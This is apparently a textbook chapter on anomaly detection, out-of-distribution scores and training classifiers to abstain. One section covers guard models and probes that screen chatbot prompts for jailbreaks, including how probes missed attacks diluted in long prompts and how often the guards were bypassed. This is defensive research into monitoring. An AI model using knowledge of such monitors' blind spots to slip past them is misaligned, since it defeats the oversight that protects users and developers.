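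Thresholds can go out of date even when neither model changes. Suppose the scores of ordinary inputs follow a bell curve, and the team sets the threshold to refuse the highest 5%. If a new camera raises all scores by half a standard deviation, the detector refuses 12.6% of ordinary inputs. In the earlier example, false alarms would rise from 4,995 to about 12,600 a day, which somebody will notice. If the camera instead lowers the scores by the same amount, refusals of ordinary inputs fall to 1.6%. The team could mistake this for an improvement, even though the detector also lets more anomalies through if their scores have fallen too.

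When refusals increase, the team can reset the threshold using recent inputs, once it has checked that they are clean. But if it resets the threshold every time without finding out why refusals increased, it loses evidence of drift.

In safety-critical systems, maintenance also includes the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, point out that retraining creates a new model, and the old safety case may no longer apply to it. Even a small change in the data can affect the model unpredictably, so current practice would require a full assessment and a new safety case after each retraining.

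Picardi and colleagues propose a process they call transfer assurance, which would keep the parts of the argument that a change does not affect. It has three stages:

1. Build the model and its safety case, and create monitors for the assumptions in that case. If the developers trained a speech recogniser only on adult voices, for example, they need a monitor that detects other voices.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to change the model, have people assess which parts of the safety case are affected. Retraining may be unnecessary if the team can restrict how the system is used.
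3. If retraining is necessary, plan it so that as much of the model as possible stays fixed, reassess only the affected parts of the safety case, and update or recreate the monitors.

The speech recogniser shows why developers have to update the monitors when they update the model. If they retrain it on children's voices and it learns to recognise them well, the old monitor will still flag those voices, as it was designed to, but the alarms will now be false.

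Transfer assurance is a proposal, and its potential savings remain uncertain. Picardi and colleagues say they don't yet have a strategy for assuring only part of a model that learns in stages. There is also no guidance on when to collect more data and when to restrict the system's use instead.

Later work by the same group shows how much a monitor can depend on one version of a predictor. Vardal and colleagues built a monitor for a classifier of German speed-limit signs. They applied five levels of haze and five of blur to 4,110 images, producing 102,750 images across 25 combinations. They ran the classifier on each of the 25 sets and labelled the set by the classifier's accuracy. Above 70%, the car could drive normally; between 40% and 70%, it had to limit its speed; below 40%, it had to stop or hand over to a person. They trained a neural network to predict the label from a single image.

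If later retraining makes the classifier better at reading signs in haze, some labels become wrong. The team must then run the new classifier on all 102,750 images, relabel the sets and retrain the monitor. Adding a third fault, such as noise, at five levels would increase the number of images to 513,750.

The monitor predicted the right label for 92% of test images. Its accuracy would probably be lower on new signs, because the researchers split the altered images at random, and versions of the same original photograph could appear in both the training and the test data. The 92% is also not the share of errors caught, because every image in a set has the same label, including those that the classifier read correctly.

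### Guard models for language models

Companies that offer chatbots face the same choice between a separate detector and one built on the predictor. A *guard model* is a separate model that screens the prompts people send to a language model, the language model's replies, or both. Companies usually use one to block requests for dangerous help, including *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

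*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of guard models that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules that names harmful categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. They used language models to generate example prompts and replies for each category, then trained the guard models on those examples.

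These classifiers detect kinds of harm that somebody has already described, so they are not general anomaly detectors. A strange but harmless prompt should pass, and a dangerous request may also pass if the constitution doesn't cover that area. They also don't check whether the main model's answer is correct. They are closer to the detector that Zimmermann and colleagues trained on known failures than to one fitted only to normal data. To cover a new kind of harm, the developers add it to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

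One classifier screens the prompt, and the other scores the reply after every token (a word or piece of a word) and can stop it partway through. Because this check runs as the model writes, users can read the reply without waiting for it to finish. The system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

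*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation needed for screening by using two stages. The first stage uses little computation and checks every exchange, passing suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. A false alarm in the first stage therefore leads only to a second check, which the user need not notice.

The formula for serial placement explains most of the saving. Suppose one check by the second stage takes 1 unit of computation. In an early version, the first stage was a language model that took about a third as much and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average per exchange was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units, and the first stage used 77% of it. The researchers then replaced the first stage with a *linear probe*, an on-model detector that takes a weighted sum of the main model's activations and adds almost no computation.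 It passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which gives an average of 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of the earlier average, matching the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The final system uses 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation. If the previous generation added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new system would add about 0.8%, close to the estimate of roughly 1% that *Exstill* attributes to Anthropic. Other kinds of monitoring can require more. *Exstill* also reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model for signs of misalignment, and that the company describes the compute required as significant.

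The improvement in refusals is less clear. The final system would have refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long test on real traffic, in which it scored queries without blocking them. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older figure was an increase in refusals and the new one is a total. Their own comparison on real traffic gives refusal rates of 0.073% for the previous generation, 0.036% for the two-stage system without the probe, and 0.050% for the final system. Adding the probe greatly reduced the computation needed for screening but slightly increased refusals. The final system was also the hardest to get past, with about a quarter as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as the previous generation.

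Even a 0.05% refusal rate means 500 refusals per million queries. If ten of those million queries were dangerous and the system refused all ten, 98% of its refusals would be false alarms.

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They note that checking every conversation with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor.

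The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts and Flash 0.3%, a difference of 4,000 false alarms per million prompts. When the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash, the error was lower than for either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

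Probes can fail when inputs differ from their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained most of theirs on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, many containing entire codebases. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks, because the harmful part was a tiny fraction of the text. The probe they selected averages its score over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, and it missed 3%. Training another design on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the computing resources. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini, drawing on these results.

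A probe also needs upkeep because it reads the activations of one model, and its weights would be of little use on another. Anthropic's researchers developed their probe on Claude Sonnet 4, and the version they tested on real traffic used the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A guard model that reads only text can stay in place when the main model changes, although the team should test the pair again.

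## Detecting anomalies from the predictor's own activations and outputs

The probes in Claude and Gemini were trained on examples of harmful prompts, but on-model detection can also work without examples of what it should catch. Hinkamp and colleagues argue that a trained predictor already contains much of the information about normal data that a separate detector would have to learn again. They read this information from the predictor's *activations*, the numbers its neurons compute for each input.

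### RangeAD step by step

Their method, RangeAD, needs a trained neural network and a set of clean inputs:

1. Run the clean inputs through the predictor and record the activation of each monitored neuron.
2. For each neuron, keep the interval between a low and a high quantile of its activations. With 1% quantiles and 1,000 clean inputs, the interval leaves out roughly the ten lowest and the ten highest values.
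3. Run a new input through the predictor, which also produces the prediction.
4. Count the neurons whose activations fall outside their intervals. This count is the anomaly score.
5. Refuse the input if the count reaches a threshold.

Suppose RangeAD monitors 2,000 neurons with 1% quantiles. Each neuron's interval excludes 2% of the clean inputs, so a clean input puts an average of 40 neurons outside their intervals. In one experiment, Hinkamp and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 10% of the neurons, which here would be 200, five times the average for a clean input.

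An average of 40 out-of-range neurons per normal input doesn't determine how many normal inputs the detector rejects at a threshold of 200. If the neurons varied independently, the count would have a standard deviation of about 6 and would almost never reach 200. But neurons in a real network tend to respond together, so one slightly odd input can push many of them out of range at once. If a fifth of normal inputs had 200 neurons out of range and the rest had none, the average would still be 40. A team therefore has to check the threshold on held-out normal inputs, as with any other detector.

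The width of the intervals also affects the AUROC and the number of false alarms. When Hinkamp and colleagues extended the intervals beyond the lowest and highest activations on clean data, they got the fewest false alarms, but the AUROC never exceeded 0.76, compared with almost 0.8 for quantile intervals. Intervals based on the middle half of the activations, extended on both sides, reached a similar AUROC to quantile intervals but raised many more false alarms.

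### Results on tables, images and sound

On 12 tabular datasets, RangeAD had a mean AUROC of at least 0.79, compared with 0.76 for an autoencoder. It took about 2 milliseconds to score, while the fastest other method took 3.7.

For images, the predictor was a classifier trained on ImageNet, and the anomalies were optical illusions and photographs of space. The comparison methods were an isolation forest, an autoencoder and DeepSVDD, a one-class neural network method. When the anomalies included the space photographs, every version of RangeAD had an AUROC at least 0.2 higher than all three. On the optical illusions alone, the isolation forest had the highest AUROC, by 0.004. RangeAD took about 0.014 seconds to score the test images, the isolation forest about 0.8 seconds, and the other two between two and just over four minutes.

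The sound test used recordings from city streets. The researchers trained a classifier on sounds such as barking dogs and building work, but not gunshots, then tested whether each detector could pick out gunshots.

| Detector | AUROC for gunshots | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|
| RangeAD, 0.1% quantiles | 0.914 | 0.010 s |
| RangeAD, 1% quantiles | 0.880 | 0.014 s |
| Autoencoder | 0.800 | 0.883 s |
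| DeepSVDD | 0.793 | 0.518 s |
| Isolation forest | 0.694 | 0.071 s |

### Weaknesses in the evidence for RangeAD

The timings leave out the predictor's own run, which RangeAD needs because it checks the predictor's activations. This is reasonable if the predictor processes every input anyway. But a separate detector in serial placement can reject an input before the predictor starts, saving computation that RangeAD can't avoid. With the 10-millisecond detector and 40-millisecond predictor from the earlier example, the separate detector would raise its alarm after 10 milliseconds, while RangeAD would usually have to wait for most of the predictor's 40.

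The image comparison also put two of the competing detectors at a disadvantage. Because of limited memory, the researchers trained the autoencoder and DeepSVDD on only a tenth of the ImageNet test set. In one image test, the autoencoder's AUROC was 0.43, which is worse than chance and suggests that it was a weak baseline. All three competing detectors in the image and sound tests were separate from the predictive model, so those results don't show whether RangeAD improves on older on-model methods.

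More importantly, the experiments measure how well RangeAD finds anomalies but don't check which inputs the predictor gets wrong. Hinkamp and colleagues' most serious objection to separate detectors was that what a detector treats as normal may not match what the predictor can handle, and their results don't test whether RangeAD matches any better. The sound classifier got only about 65% of ordinary recordings right. A detector that accepted all of those recordings and refused every gunshot would have a perfect AUROC, but about a third of the answers it let through would be wrong. A good match can't be assumed, because the isolation forest that Guerin and colleagues fitted to a classifier's features did no better than random refusal at catching errors.

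The researchers also measured detection on the tabular data after each round of the predictor's training. Detection improved with training, but even before any training, RangeAD had a higher average AUROC than almost all the methods it was compared with. An untrained network's weights are random, so they contain no information about normal data. Its neurons combine the input variables in random ways, and an interval on each combination already catches many anomalies. Much of RangeAD's success on tabular data therefore seems to come from checking a large number of combinations. A team could get that benefit from a random network unrelated to the predictor.

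Making the predictor's layers larger, up to about 750 neurons each, improved both its accuracy and RangeAD's AUROC. This is consistent with the idea that more accurate predictors make better detectors, but larger layers also give RangeAD more intervals to check, which could also explain the higher AUROC.

### Scores from the outputs

Older on-model methods use only the predictor's outputs. The last layer of a classifier computes one number for each class, called a *logit*. If z_k is the logit for class k, the softmax function turns the K logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

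p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest of these numbers. It is the confidence behind the simple rule that Jaeger and colleagues tested.

The *energy* score also takes account of how large the logits are:

E(x) = −log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Here a higher value means a more abnormal input. Three invented sets of logits show how the two scores differ.

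| Logits for three classes | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | −10.0 |
| 3, −5, −6 | 0.9995 | −3.0 |
| 10, 10, 1 | 0.50 | −10.7 |

The second set is the first with 7 subtracted from every logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives both sets the same confidence. The second set has higher energy because the network responded more weakly to every class, which can be a sign of an unfamiliar input. In the third set, the network responded strongly to two classes. This set has the lowest energy of the three, so an energy detector would accept the input, although the predictor may well choose the wrong one of the two classes. The softmax rule would reject it. Energy is therefore better suited to detecting unusual inputs, and maximum softmax probability to detecting likely errors.

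Classifiers are not trained to lower their confidence on unfamiliar inputs. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) plotted the softmax outputs of a network trained on three kinds of clothing and then shown a fourth. The network tended to put nearly all the probability on one or two classes, just as it did for the kinds it was trained on. The researchers therefore had to test confidence thresholds as high as 0.9 and 0.99, and even these worked poorly when the network had been trained on few of the test classes.

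Some errors produce no output to score. *TRIM* (2026) points out that when an object-detection model overlooks a pedestrian, there may be no box around the pedestrian and so no confidence value. A detector for missed objects has to use something else, such as the model's activations.

### Distances between activations

The Mahalanobis distance uses the predictor's activations instead of its outputs. Let h(x) be the list of activations in the last layer before the logits, μ_c the average of these lists for class c, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The anomaly score is the squared distance:

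s(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

With a single activation, this score is the squared number of standard deviations from the nearest class average. With several, it also accounts for correlations between them. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An input that raises both by 2 from the average scores about 4.2, while an input that raises one by 2 and lowers the other by 2 scores 80. If the activations follow a bell curve, RangeAD's 1% quantiles lie 2.3 standard deviations from the average, so RangeAD would count neither neuron as out of range for either input.

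The formula assumes that the activations for each class form a cloud with the same elliptical shape. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that real activations may not fit this assumption, and that the score failed on some OOD inputs, including simple synthetic ones, in earlier evaluations. A nearest-neighbour detector on the same activations doesn't need the assumption, but the team has to store the activations of the reference inputs and search them for each new input.

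### Boxes around activations

Outside-the-Box, the method that Guérin and colleagues found best at catching errors, stores only a few boxes. Henzinger and colleagues build them as follows:

1. Run the training inputs through the predictor and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, record the activations in one or more layers close to the output.
3. Divide the activations of each class into clusters.
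4. Around each cluster, draw a box from the lowest to the highest value of every neuron.

The predictor assigns each new input to a class. The detector accepts the input only if the predictor's activations lie inside one of the boxes for that class.

In their worked example, a layer has two neurons and the predictor chooses between two classes. The box for class A runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. The box for class B runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. The detector accepts an input with activations of 0.02 and 0.35 if the predictor outputs B, but rejects it if the predictor outputs A. It always rejects an input with activations of 0.20 and 0.40, which lies in neither box. RangeAD keeps one interval per neuron for all classes together. If those intervals stretched from the lowest to the highest value, they would run from 0 to 0.52 and from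 0.27 to 0.51, so 0.20 and 0.40 would both count as normal.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the boxes by training networks on some classes in a collection and then running them on all the classes. Unlike Hinkamp and colleagues, they compared each alarm with the prediction. They counted an alarm as false if the prediction was right, and a missing alarm as a failure if the prediction was wrong. Checking the boxes took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. For handwritten digits, boxes in the last hidden layer were enough when the network had been trained on most of the digits, but when it had been trained on only a few, checking several layers caught more errors. A tighter shape with diagonal sides took 121 seconds on the test images, compared with 2 seconds for boxes in four layers, and gave fewer correct alarms and more false ones.

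The boxes need plenty of training data. Every correctly classified training input lies inside a box by construction, but a new input of a known class may fall just outside. For German traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters and made the boxes 10% larger.

The original method only accepts or refuses an input, so it gives no score that a team can adjust. Yahiaoui and colleagues count how many values fall outside each box for the predicted class and take the lowest count. An input that fits any of these boxes scores 0. The count is similar to RangeAD's but uses separate limits for each class and cluster.

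They also adapt the method to convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detector, called a channel, at every position in an image. For each channel, they record only the lowest and highest activations and the share of positions where the channel is active, because recording each position separately would make the boxes sensitive to where an object appears.

Early layers are sometimes better to monitor than layers near the output. *TRIM* reports that in models that detect objects in lidar data, early layers are more informative because they keep more detail about position. A team should therefore compare several layers on its own predictor.

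### Features that a classifier has no reason to learn

All these methods depend on unfamiliar inputs producing unfamiliar activations or outputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that there is often no reason to expect this. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes from one another, and it doesn't have to learn the features that would separate those classes from everything else.

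To show this, the researchers trained a network to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A smaller network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

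These networks distinguished only two or three classes. To find out how much of the problem remains in larger classifiers, the researchers tested four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They trained a simple linear classifier, which they called the oracle, on the networks' activations for images labeled as normal or OOD, then used it to classify new images. Because no real detector has this information, they treated the oracle's remaining error as the minimum for any method that uses those activations. Even the oracle made mistakes on the harder OOD images, which suggests that the networks had not learned some of the necessary features.

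The researchers call this error "irreducible", which is a little too strong. The oracle could only take a weighted sum of the activations, so a more flexible model might have separated more of the images. It also used only the last layer before the logits, whereas RangeAD and the newer box method can monitor earlier layers, which may retain information that the last layer discards.

A second part of the error arises because the detector also uses features that don't help separate normal images from OOD ones. The researchers found the directions in which the activations varied most across normal and OOD images together, and kept the number of directions that gave the best detection. Using only those directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one collection of OOD images made detection worse on others, so a team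 that doesn't know what anomalies to expect can't choose the right directions in advance.

### Uncertainty about the label

Another problem with output-based scores is that they measure whether the predictor is unsure which label to give. An ordinary photograph that contains objects from several classes, such as a desk and a laptop, may leave the predictor unsure. In the researchers' tests, output-based scores distinguished such ImageNet photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, images of striped textures belong to no ImageNet class, but the networks were often so confident about them that detection was close to chance.

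The researchers tested 14 models on three collections of OOD images. The mean FPR@95 was 66.5% for maximum softmax probability and above 60% for energy and two other output-based scores, so these detectors accepted most of the OOD images. The table gives figures for three models on two collections. ImageNet-OOD contains classes that resemble ImageNet classes but are not in ImageNet.

| Predictor | ImageNet-OOD, softmax | ImageNet-OOD, energy | Textures, softmax | Textures, energy |
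|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 64.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 77.8% | 66.2% | 59.4% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56.2% | 46.9% | 48.0% | 38.9% |

FPR@95 was even higher in a test on text. The predictor was a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with an accuracy of 96.3%. On sentence pairs from image captions, every output-based score had an FPR@95 of at least 95%. However, the caption pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so the predictor may have judged many of them correctly. Accepting a correctly judged pair would count as a failure of OOD detection but not as a missed error.

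Another approach estimates how uncertain the predictor's parameters remain after training, for example by training several networks and checking whether they disagree. In one experiment with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, a method of this kind became worse at detecting other classes as training data was added. More photographs of dogs reduce uncertainty about how to recognise a dog, but they provide no information about what else the classifier may encounter.

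### Larger models and harder tests

Larger models trained on more varied data learn more features, including some that happen to separate unknown classes from known ones. The table shows that this improves detection. But even with the largest model in the table, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was trained on a huge collection of internet images, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best practical method did worse.

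Newer results are much better on some collections. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 on-model scores on the classifier EVA02-L. With the best score for each collection, FPR@95 was 1.2% for photographs of plants, 16.9% for the hand-checked NINCO collection and 18.8% for ImageNet-OOD. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since a team can't know beforehand which of the 21 scores will work best. EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that detection on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for models trained this way, so the "unknown" classes were probably not entirely unknown to EVA02-L.

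Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet itself. They examined 2,597 images that earlier annotators had been unable to assign to any of the 1,000 classes, and found 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes. One, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray, shows a fish called a Denison barb. On these images, the best score for EVA02-L had an FPR@95 of 65.0%, and the best result among the eight classifiers they tested was 64.4%, from a model with 6.7 billion parameters. People had once mistaken these images for known classes, so they are harder than most images a deployed system would receive, but wrong answers on them are also easy to overlook.

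The same paper also tested models that compare images with written labels. One of them, SigLIP2-g, had an FPR@95 of 6.0% when given the correct names of all the unknown objects, but about 51% when given a list of similar objects suggested by another language model. This is evidence that the larger part of the problem is the lack of correct names, since SigLIP2-g already had most of the necessary features.

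Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in classifiers of documents, text and images. He measured how each classifier's internal representation changed when he switched off parts of the network. A linear model trained on labelled normal and OOD inputs could separate the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00 across 19 settings. None of the detectors fitted only to normal data did as well. This helps explain why developers train the probes in language models on examples of harmful prompts.

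Balachandran also found a mistake that can make an on-model detector look far worse than it is. In one test, he treated office memos as the unknown class, although the classifier had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 0.555, and it rose to 0.937 after he removed the memos and retrained the classifier. A team that creates an artificial unknown class has to remove it from both the predictor's training data and the detector's reference data.

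### How far a different goal answers the objection

These experiments measure OOD detection, but a team may care only about wrong predictions. For errors on known classes, this answers the objection well. The photograph of a desk and a laptop is in-distribution, so an OOD detector should accept it, but an error detector has good reason to flag it because the predictor may give a label that counts as wrong. Uncertainty about the label is therefore a sensible measure for finding likely mistakes, even though it is the wrong one for finding unknown classes. This fits Jaeger and colleagues' finding that the softmax rule did better than the Mahalanobis score on unfamiliar varieties of known classes.

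Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained two versions of a classifier on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another. The CutMix version was better at recognising handwritten digits as OOD, but its confidence was a worse guide to its own errors on ordinary images.

The answer also works for covariate shifts that the predictor handles, but not for novel classes. A dog that the classifier calls a cat is both an OOD input and a wrong prediction, and changing the goal doesn't provide the missing features. How much this matters depends on how often novel classes occur. Suppose the classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks remains 95% accurate on those classes. If one input in 1,000 is a dog, dogs cause about 2% of the errors. If one in 20 is a dog, they cause just over half, and a score that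 barely separates dogs from cats would probably catch few of them.

Adding a specialised OOD score to the softmax rule does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues found that such scores helped considerably with far-OOD inputs but only marginally with near-OOD ones, where the missing features matter most. For near-OOD inputs, the objection supports using a second model with different features, such as the DINO model that Zimmermann and colleagues added to YOLOv8. Such a model may have learned features that distinguish dogs from cats, even if the predictor has not.

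## Training the predictor to abstain

A team can train the predictor itself to learn which inputs to refuse, as an alternative to adding a second model for this. The team first has to decide when refusing is better than risking a wrong answer.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs E, a refusal costs R, and the predictor's best answer has a probability p of being correct. Answering costs (1 − p) × E on average, so the system should answer if:

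(1 − p) × E < R, or equivalently p > 1 − R/E

Under Chow's rule, a system answers only when the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of refusing. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who studied the option of refusing as early as 1957. Suppose a refusal costs $1, an error costs $5, and p is the probability that the answer is correct. The system should then answer when p is above 0.8. At p = 0.9, answering costs $0.50 on average, so the system should answer. At p = 0.7, answering costs $1.50, so it should refuse. If an error costs $100, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the system should refuse in both cases.

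When a system chooses between only two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5. The system should therefore never refuse if the penalty for a refusal is more than half the penalty for an error.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the cost of refusing can also differ between inputs. Suppose misreading a retinal photograph costs $100. If the patient is still in the room and a retake costs $2, the system should answer only when p is above 0.98. If refusing means a $20 appointment at another clinic, the threshold falls to 0.80. At p = 0.9, the system should therefore request a retake in the first case but answer in the second.

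*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on whether p is above or below the limit. With a limit of 0.8, the decision is the same for 0.88 and 0.96. A model could therefore learn which side of the limit p falls on without learning to estimate probabilities accurately.

### Why confident errors get through

Chow's rule uses the true probability that the answer is correct. Nobody knows that probability, so systems use the predictor's confidence instead. Suppose the earlier classifier of cars and trucks labels a dog "truck" with a confidence of 0.99. If an error costs $5, the rule gives an average cost of five cents for answering, but the answer is wrong and costs the full $5. With the true probability, which is zero, the system would have refused to answer.

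*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why even a very good classifier can behave like this. The best rule for catching errors on known classes rejects inputs that could belong to either of two classes. The best rule for catching OOD inputs compares how common an input is among normal data with how common it is among OOD data. The two rules can disagree completely. For example, suppose two equally common classes have inputs that follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct probability of the second class is 0.5 for an input of 0, 0.88 for an input of 1 and 0.99995 for an input of 5. The input of 5 is four standard deviations from the nearest centre and probably belongs to neither class, but a perfectly trained classifier is more confident about it than about a typical member of the second class.

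Adjusting a predictor's confidence after training does little to help it choose which inputs to refuse. A predictor is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a classifier, divides all its logits by the same number. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that this rarely changes how predictions rank by confidence. A system that refuses the 10% of inputs with the lowest confidence will therefore refuse nearly the same inputs after rescaling.

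Zhu and colleagues found the same in their experiments. For one classifier trained on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling changed the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.850 to 0.847. Focal loss, a training method that gives less weight to easy examples, reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 15.0 to 5.7 percentage points but did not improve the ranking. Calibration is still important for a team that uses 1 − R/E directly as its threshold, because a confidence of 0.8 then has to mean an 80% chance of being correct.

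Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the predictor is 80% accurate, the ideal system can accept 80% of inputs without making an error. They attribute the shortfall of real systems to five causes: labels that the input doesn't determine, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking of predictions, too little data, and other factors, including imperfect training and distribution shift. Most methods that train a predictor to abstain try to improve this ranking.

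### Learning when to refuse

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, added a second output to a classifier. For each input x, it produces a number g(x) between 0 and 1, and the system refuses the input if this number is too low. Training minimises:

L = ½ × [L_sel + 32 × max(0, T − a)²] + ½ × L_aux

L_sel is the average prediction loss on the training examples, with each example weighted by g(x). The network can therefore lower L_sel by giving a low g(x) to examples it predicts poorly. To stop it from refusing everything, the next term adds a penalty if the acceptance rate a, which is the average of g(x), falls below a target T. Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.1. Refusing the last one reduces L_sel from 0.6 to 0.1. If T is 0.75, this incurs no penalty, but if T is 1, the penalty is 2, which outweighs the 0.5 reduction in L_sel.

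L_aux is the ordinary loss of a third output, which must classify every example. The team discards this output after training. Without L_aux, the network would mainly fit the easy examples before it had learned useful features. Geifman and El-Yaniv illustrate the main idea with an exam in which students answer five of ten questions. A student who studies only the five easiest topics may do better than one who studies all ten.

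On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet made fewer errors than a standard network that abstained when its softmax confidence fell below a threshold. When each accepted 90% of images, SelectiveNet got 2.43% of them wrong and the standard network 2.89%. At 70%, the error rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. The standard network got 6.79% of all test images wrong, so if it had rejected those images first, no errors would have remained at either acceptance rate.

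SelectiveNet also needs held-out data to set its threshold. A network that Geifman and El-Yaniv trained to accept 70% of images accepted 77% of the test images. They corrected this using held-out images, which didn't need labels.

Another method, Deep Gamblers, adds refusal as an extra class. The network divides its probability between the ordinary classes and the refusal, like a gambler who bets some money and keeps the rest. The loss is:

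L = −log(o × p_y + p_refuse)

Here p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct class, and o is the payout on a winning bet. A network that minimises this loss should bet on a class only if its true probability is above 1/o. A payout of 1.25 gives a threshold of 0.8, which is also the threshold under Chow's rule when an error is penalised five times as heavily as a refusal.

Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a weakness of both methods in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*. They trained networks with each method, then refused half of the test images based on either the score the network had learned for this purpose or its ordinary softmax confidence. The table gives the share of accepted images that each network got wrong. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class version of ImageNet.

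| Training method | CIFAR-100, learned score | CIFAR-100, softmax | ImageNet-100, learned score | ImageNet-100, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 10.4% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Deep Gamblers | 13.5% | 4.4% | 18.9% | 6.2% |
| SYNC | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 5.6% |

For SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, the learned score was worse at identifying which inputs to refuse than the softmax confidence of the same network. On ImageNet-100, using the refusal output of Deep Gamblers to refuse 90% of the images reduced the error rate on the rest only from 20.8% to 17.5%.

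Mishra and colleagues attribute SelectiveNet's weakness to the scarcity of errors on training data, which leaves the selection output with few examples that are worth refusing. Their own method, SYNC, adds a term to SelectiveNet's loss that keeps g(x) close to a power of the softmax confidence:

μ × (g(x) − (highest softmax probability)^γ)²

This made the learned score much better, but the result depends on γ. With 60% of CIFAR-100 images accepted, the error rate was 6.2% for γ = 0.5 and 12.8% for γ = 2.5. The two CIFAR-100 figures for SYNC in the table come from networks with different values of γ, so a team could not get both from one network. A team that trains with any of these methods should check whether the learned score is better than softmax confidence before using it.

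### Training on examples of abnormal inputs

SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers learn from ordinary data alone, so they have no examples of what a novel class looks like. *Outlier exposure* supplies such examples. The team collects images that belong to none of the predictor's classes and trains the predictor to be unsure about them:

L = (average loss on ordinary inputs) + α × (average loss on outliers)

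The loss for ordinary inputs is the usual −log p_y. The target for outliers is an equal probability for every class. With ten classes, a network that gives each class 0.1 has an outlier loss of 2.3, the lowest possible. A network that gives one class 0.99 and divides the rest equally has an outlier loss of 6.1.

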